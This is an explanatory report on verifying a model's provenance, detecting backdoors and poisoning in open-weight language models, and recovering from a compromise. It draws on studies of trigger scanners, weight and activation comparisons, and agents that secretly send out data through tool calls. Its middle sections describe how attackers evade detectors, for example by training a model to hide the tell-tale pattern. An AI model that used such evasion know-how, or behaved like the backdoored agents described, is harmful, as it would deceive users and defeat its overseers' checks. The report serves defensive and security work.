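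The most ambitious claim for these methods is that an outsider could confirm that a model came from the data and code its maker names. Quantisation, which produces a smaller copy of a model, is a useful first test because it is much simpler than training. Many people run copies quantised by someone other than the model's maker, and the maker's signature does not cover those copies. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether outsiders could repeat the quantisation and get an identical file. They checked 198 of the most downloaded GGUF model repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the software environment to repeat the process, and only 19 stated which release of the quantisation program had produced the file.

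The researchers then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only the published information. They reproduced seven on a standard PC processor after also matching two details the model pages omitted. One was the exact number format of each table of weights. The other was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The eighth file came from an older release, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it.

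If the company publishes a quantised version, it should include those two details and any calibration file it used. The calibration file is necessary because Liu and Tsai could not recreate one exactly, even from the same text.

#### Repeating the training

Training is harder to repeat because of the rounding differences described at the start, but an outsider can repeat it exactly if the company fixes the hardware, the software versions and the order of the data. The cost depends on which part of the training the outsider repeats. If a GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, repeating the company's fine-tuning would take about 14 GPU-hours and cost around $40. Repeating the pretraining of its base model, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would take 4.4 million GPU-hours and cost about $13 million. With the fivefold slowdown of *OPEN-1B*, the costs would be about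 $200 for fine-tuning and $65 million for pretraining.

An auditor could save money by repeating only some training steps, chosen at random after the developer has published the hashes of its checkpoints. If an attacker secretly added one poisoned document to each of 250 steps in a run of 500,000, the auditor would need to repeat about 6,000 steps, at a cost of roughly $800,000, for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the poisoned steps. If the attacker changed only one step, the auditor would have to repeat 95% of the run for the same chance. The auditor also needs the weights from just before each chosen step. Saving them at every step would take 70 petabytes, and saving them less often means repeating more steps to reach the chosen one.

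For fine-tuning, the auditor can repeat the whole run, but this requires the training data, which includes 30,000 examples from customers. The company cannot make those public, so it would need an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, and everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

#### Hardware attestation and proofs of training

Hardware attestation doesn't require showing anyone the data. The processor signs a statement that a particular program read a dataset with one hash and produced weights with another, and outsiders check the signature. They have to trust the chip's design and its maker. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite past attacks that extracted secrets from the protected areas of Intel's processors. Attestation is also of limited use if outsiders know only the dataset's hash. The company could have an auditor inspect the examples once and sign a statement about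 the dataset with that hash, which outsiders could match to the hash in the processor's statement.

Researchers have also looked for proofs of training that don't depend on special hardware. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that a developer save checkpoints and the order of the data so that a verifier could repeat selected steps. Ordinary training is not exactly repeatable, so the verifier accepts results that are close enough. Attackers can exploit that tolerance by constructing a false history that stays within it. Several of the same researchers acknowledged the problem in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). The verifier would not need the tolerance if training were exactly repeatable, so the recent work on deterministic training also matters for security.

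A zero-knowledge proof would be stronger still. It is a mathematical proof that lets anyone check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters took about 15 minutes. If the company trains on 64 examples at a time, its fine-tuning has 782 steps. Proving that many steps at the same speed would take about eight days even for the small image model, and the company's model is 7,000 times larger.

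The company can therefore support the claim for its own fine-tuning with an auditor's help and a few hundred dollars of computing. For the base model, it needs a publisher willing to release the data, code and checkpoints, and it could make this a criterion when choosing a model.

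## Testing a model for tampering and recovering from a compromise

Even good training records can't reveal a poisoned example that the company itself approved, so someone also has to examine the finished weights. The invented company has to test both the base model and the changes from its own fine-tuning. The changes are easier to test because the company has the weights from before and after fine-tuning, as well as the 50,000 examples.

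### Four ways to examine a finished model

The easiest check is to compare the model with an earlier checkpoint. If the company trained only an adapter, the base model's files should still match their original hashes. If training changed all the weights, software can subtract the old weights from the new ones and look for unusual patterns in the differences, or give both models the same prompts and compare the words each is likely to produce.

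Behavioural tests, which check only what the model does, can miss a backdoor even when a test contains the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that gives the same visible answer with or without the trigger, but when the trigger is present, it also sends data to an attacker through an extra tool call. The company should therefore record every tool call during testing as well as the answers. Published results for behavioural detectors can also be based on very little evidence. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, from tests on one backdoored model.

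In a trigger search, software tries many phrases to find one that changes the model's behaviour. Other methods examine activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it processes a prompt. A trigger may produce unusual activations even if the answer looks normal.

### Microsoft's search for triggers

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner for open-weight models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

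1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often repeat their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of the strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
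4. It tests the ten best candidates. If any of them changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The researchers planted backdoors in 45 models and downloaded two more backdoored models from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but one that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

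The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

These results may be too optimistic for the company's situation. Half of the training examples for the fixed sentence were poisoned, whereas an attacker might plant 50 among the company's 50,000. A model that has seen so few poisoned examples may not repeat them as readily. The last step also needs a way to measure the bad behaviour. The researchers built one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that subtly changed financial advice would need a third. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

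For its own fine-tuning, the company can skip the first step and take candidate phrases directly from its examples. Suppose 3,000 unusual phrases each occur in at least 20 examples. Trying each phrase with 20 questions gives 60,000 answers, or 12 million tokens at 200 tokens per answer. At 1,000 tokens a second, this takes a little over three hours. The search would find many backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase, but not those triggered by a topic or a date. Topic triggers are hard to identify even for researchers who already know what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct them in simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

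### Comparing a model with its base

Comparing a model with its base model can reveal a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter model many times, sometimes adding a backdoor that made the code it generated contact a different web address. A program summarised each weight change on one page, listing the words it affected most. A language model acting as reviewer then read the page with a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. When the statement allowed the new address, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models, so it was not just flagging any change.

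Bulut also tried a simpler method that ran both models on six example tasks and listed the words that had become more likely. This method found slightly more backdoors in fully fine-tuned models and far more in adapters. The company should run this comparison first, since it takes very little computing.

Two other studies looked for backdoors inserted by editing the weights directly. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested a detector that measures individual neurons (small computing units in the model), and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested Neural Sentinel, which combines several methods.

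| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: trigger search, fixed reply | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut: weight comparison, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Bulut: output comparison, full fine-tuning | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| Bulut: weight comparison, adapters | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Bulut: output comparison, adapters | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
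| *Lazare, veni foras*: neuron measurements | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*: Neural Sentinel | 5 of 5 | 17 of 17 |

Neural Sentinel marked every clean model "suspicious", so a "suspicious" verdict gave no information. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a strong language model, Claude Opus 5.5, was asked to inspect the weights. It correctly passed 96 of 103 clean models but also called 47 of 114 altered models clean.

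### Watching activations while the model runs

Methods that read activations have some of the best scores, but many of them can detect a backdoor only when a prompt contains its trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed a model, then recorded how strongly ordinary prompts activated them. Any activation outside that normal range raised an alert. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, this method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts and fewer than 1% of normal ones. At 100,000 normal requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would still produce 500 false alerts a day.

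Simpler detectors called probes have also done well. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored a triggered prompt higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time, in models that researchers built for the purpose. The company could use such a monitor in its hosted assistant, but people who download the weights would have to install their own.

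### Attackers who know the test

In most of these studies, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and did not try to hide them from the detector. A real attacker can download a published scanner and keep adjusting the model until it passes.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested small backdoored models by comparing them with clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and correctly named part of the trigger in 14 of 14. Khilar then trained backdoored models with a penalty for showing the pattern that the test looks for. The test failed on all of them, but the backdoor still worked every time and normal accuracy did not change.

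Combining methods helps somewhat, because they have different weaknesses. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several on a 4-billion-parameter model. Training the model to match its base on ordinary prompts hid backdoors from output and activation comparisons, but the weight comparison still found them. Rearranging the model's internal units hid the backdoors from the weight comparison but did not affect the other methods. No method resisted both evasions, and the researchers did not claim that a combination would stop an attacker who used both.

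An attacker can also evade detection by making the backdoor less reliable, and one who can reach thousands of users may not need a trigger that always works. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. It describes four detectors that perfectly separated clean and backdoored language models when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On models with less reliable triggers, their performance varied widely and was close to guessing in the worst case. In an earlier round, with models built to answer questions, most detectors lost little accuracy when triggers were less reliable.

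As Khilar explains, cryptographers have shown that in certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect. These proofs do not cover an attacker who can only poison training data, so scanning is probably more useful against poisoned examples than against a dishonest publisher of the base model.

Suppose one candidate base model in 20 has a backdoor. If a scan catches 88% of backdoors and passes every clean model, the chance that a model has a backdoor falls from 5% before the scan to about 0.6% after it passes. If the attackers have all trained their models to pass that scan, the chance stays at 5%. The company should still scan, but it shouldn't overlook a missing training record or an unknown publisher because a model passed.

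### The release decision

The company should decide in advance what counts as a pass and who may accept a failed check, because a launch date puts pressure on everyone involved.

| Check | What counts as a pass | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the files | The tested files and the files for release have the same hashes | Nobody |
| Training record | Every input has an approved hash; the record states what is unknown about the base model | Security lead and product owner together, for gaps in the base model's history only |
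| Comparison with the base model | The purpose of the fine-tuning explains every important change | Security lead, after a second person has repeated the test |
| Trigger search | The scan finished, and staff have explained every alert | Security lead, after a second person has repeated the test |
| Safety and quality tests | Scores reach the pass marks | Product owner and one executive, for small shortfalls only |
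| Tool use | The model makes no unexplained calls | Nobody |

An alert doesn't always mean an attack. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can learn false shortcuts from their data that look like backdoors, and that attackers may be able to exploit these shortcuts too. The company should fix such a shortcut even if nobody planted it.

The release record should contain the hashes, the version and settings of each test, the raw results and the names of the people who decided. For a waiver, it should also give the reason and an expiry date. If a better scanner appears, staff can use the record to see which releases to scan again.

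A model needs new tests after any change to its weights, including further training, a merge, a new adapter or quantisation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself activated a backdoor, so a base model could pass every test and misbehave only after the company had trained it. A new chat template or tool requires repeating at least the behavioural tests. New examples that nobody has trained on yet only need screening.

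### The first days after a compromise

Suppose a customer reports that a strange phrase makes the assistant recommend an unsafe download, and staff can reproduce it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list incident response for language model systems among the field's open problems, so the company can't rely on an established routine. It could proceed in this order:

1. Contain the damage. Switch the assistant to the previous release, take down the download page and stop any training that uses the suspect model or data. Disconnect affected machines from the network, but leave them running, because turning them off erases their memory.
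2. Replace credentials. Start with those that can publish releases or change the weights, and issue the new ones from a machine the intruder could not have reached. Cancel active login sessions too, since a new password may not end them.
3. Preserve evidence. Copy the machines' memory and disks, the logs, the dataset and the suspect weights to storage that the usual administrators cannot change. Record the hash of each copy. Nobody should rebuild a machine before this is done.
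4. Find every descendant. Search the training records for the hash of the bad file, then for the hashes of everything made from it. The list may include adapters, quantised copies, merged models and smaller models trained on its answers. It should also include any training examples that the bad model wrote.
5. Choose a remedy, and put the repaired model through the full release checks.
6. Notify users. Give the hashes of the affected files, the dates they were available, the known behaviour and what to do now.

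The first warning to users should go out on the first day, even if it only tells them to stop using a particular version. The full notice can wait until the company knows which descendant models are affected, though data protection law may set a separate deadline if the intruder took customers' text. Booth and colleagues leave the parties to agree on who does which security tasks. That agreement should also name who warns end users, because otherwise each party may assume that another has done it.

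The company will not reach everyone who downloaded its open weights, because it has no list of them and some will have published their own versions under other names. A public list of bad hashes helps people with exact copies, but not those who have quantised the model or trained it further.

### Whether learned behaviour can be removed

Rolling the assistant back to an earlier release takes minutes and is the best immediate step if that release came before the attack. The other remedies are to put filters around the model, train it further, or retrain it from a clean starting point.

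Filters can be ready in about a day. They work better as fixed limits on what the assistant may do, such as a short list of addresses it can contact, than as attempts to recognise bad behaviour. *SilentCall* cites an attack that got past two widely used guard programs and sent out users' data through disguised search requests. Filters also don't remove the backdoor from weights that other people have downloaded.

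Further training costs far less than starting again, and it can work if the developer knows the exact behaviour to remove, as with the switch to German that Souly and colleagues planted. General safety training is much less dependable. *From Poisoned to Aware* says that existing methods largely fail against backdoors because the triggers are hard to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that in *Sleeper Agents*, training against hostile prompts made the backdoors harder to detect, so a developer who did this could end up with a model that passes more tests but is just as dangerous.

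More specialised methods have done better. In targeted latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in the tested models, this was better at removing the triggered behaviour and didn't require the developer to know the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the developer could then use to remove the behaviour.

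Removing a backdoor by editing the weights is also unreliable. Khilar restored every weight that the trigger test had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The test had found only a trace of the trigger, and the behaviour came from elsewhere in the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response, though removing certain other features did suppress that response. A repair that works for one phrase may still be incomplete, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful answers.

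Research on "unlearning", or training a model to forget a subject, gives another reason for caution. Zhong and Raghunathan adjusted the activations of a model that had supposedly lost dangerous knowledge and partly restored that knowledge. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. On this evidence, further training is reasonable for a known, minor fault, but a developer who finds a deliberate backdoor should return to weights from before the attack if they exist.

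The invented company can do this easily if its own examples were the source. Repeating the fine-tuning costs about $40 in computing, so it should remove the bad examples and start again from the approved base model. If the base model is bad, the company needs a different one.

### Bad data 60% of the way through a $10 million run

The choice is much harder in pretraining. Suppose another developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model over 90 days for $10 million, spending at a steady rate. After the run ends, staff discover that a poisoned batch of web pages entered the training data 60% of the way through. The weights from just before that point took $6 million to train and appear sound. Resuming from them without the bad pages costs about $4 million, for a total of about $14 million including the original run. Restarting costs another $10 million, for a total of $20 million.

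The developer can resume training only if it kept a suitable checkpoint and can show that it came before the bad data. The table gives the latest safe starting point for different sets of records.

| What the developer kept | Where training can resume | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint every 5% of the run, and a log of which data each step used | 60% | $4 million |
| A checkpoint every 25%, and the same log | 50% | $5 million |
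| A checkpoint every 5%, but a log that only places the bad pages between 40% and 60% | 40% | $6 million |
| The same log, but only the last three checkpoints, all from after 60% | The beginning | $10 million |
| A checkpoint every 5%, but no data log | The beginning | $10 million |

A missing log can hinder recovery as much as a missing checkpoint. Without the log, the developer might have 20 sets of weights and no way to tell which are clean, since a scan could miss the backdoor in all of them.

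Keeping the checkpoints is cheap by comparison. To resume training properly, the developer needs the optimiser's state, the running record that training uses to set the size of each adjustment. With common settings, this brings a checkpoint to about 14 bytes per parameter, or roughly 1 TB. Storing twenty of them costs around $400 a month at $20 per terabyte.

Before resuming, staff should verify the checkpoint and search the first 60% of the data for pages from the same source, because a small earlier batch might already have planted the backdoor. If they find such a batch, they have to go back to a checkpoint saved before it.

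Early discovery saves money too. If staff had found the bad pages 70% of the way through the run, finishing it would still have cost $3 million. Going back to 60% would have added $1 million, and restarting $7 million.

Protecting checkpoints from deletion for only 30 days would not be enough here. The 60% checkpoint dates from day 54, so an automatic clean-up could delete it on day 84, before the run finished. The developer should keep a set of checkpoints spaced across the run, along with the data log, for as long as anyone uses the model or any model derived from it.
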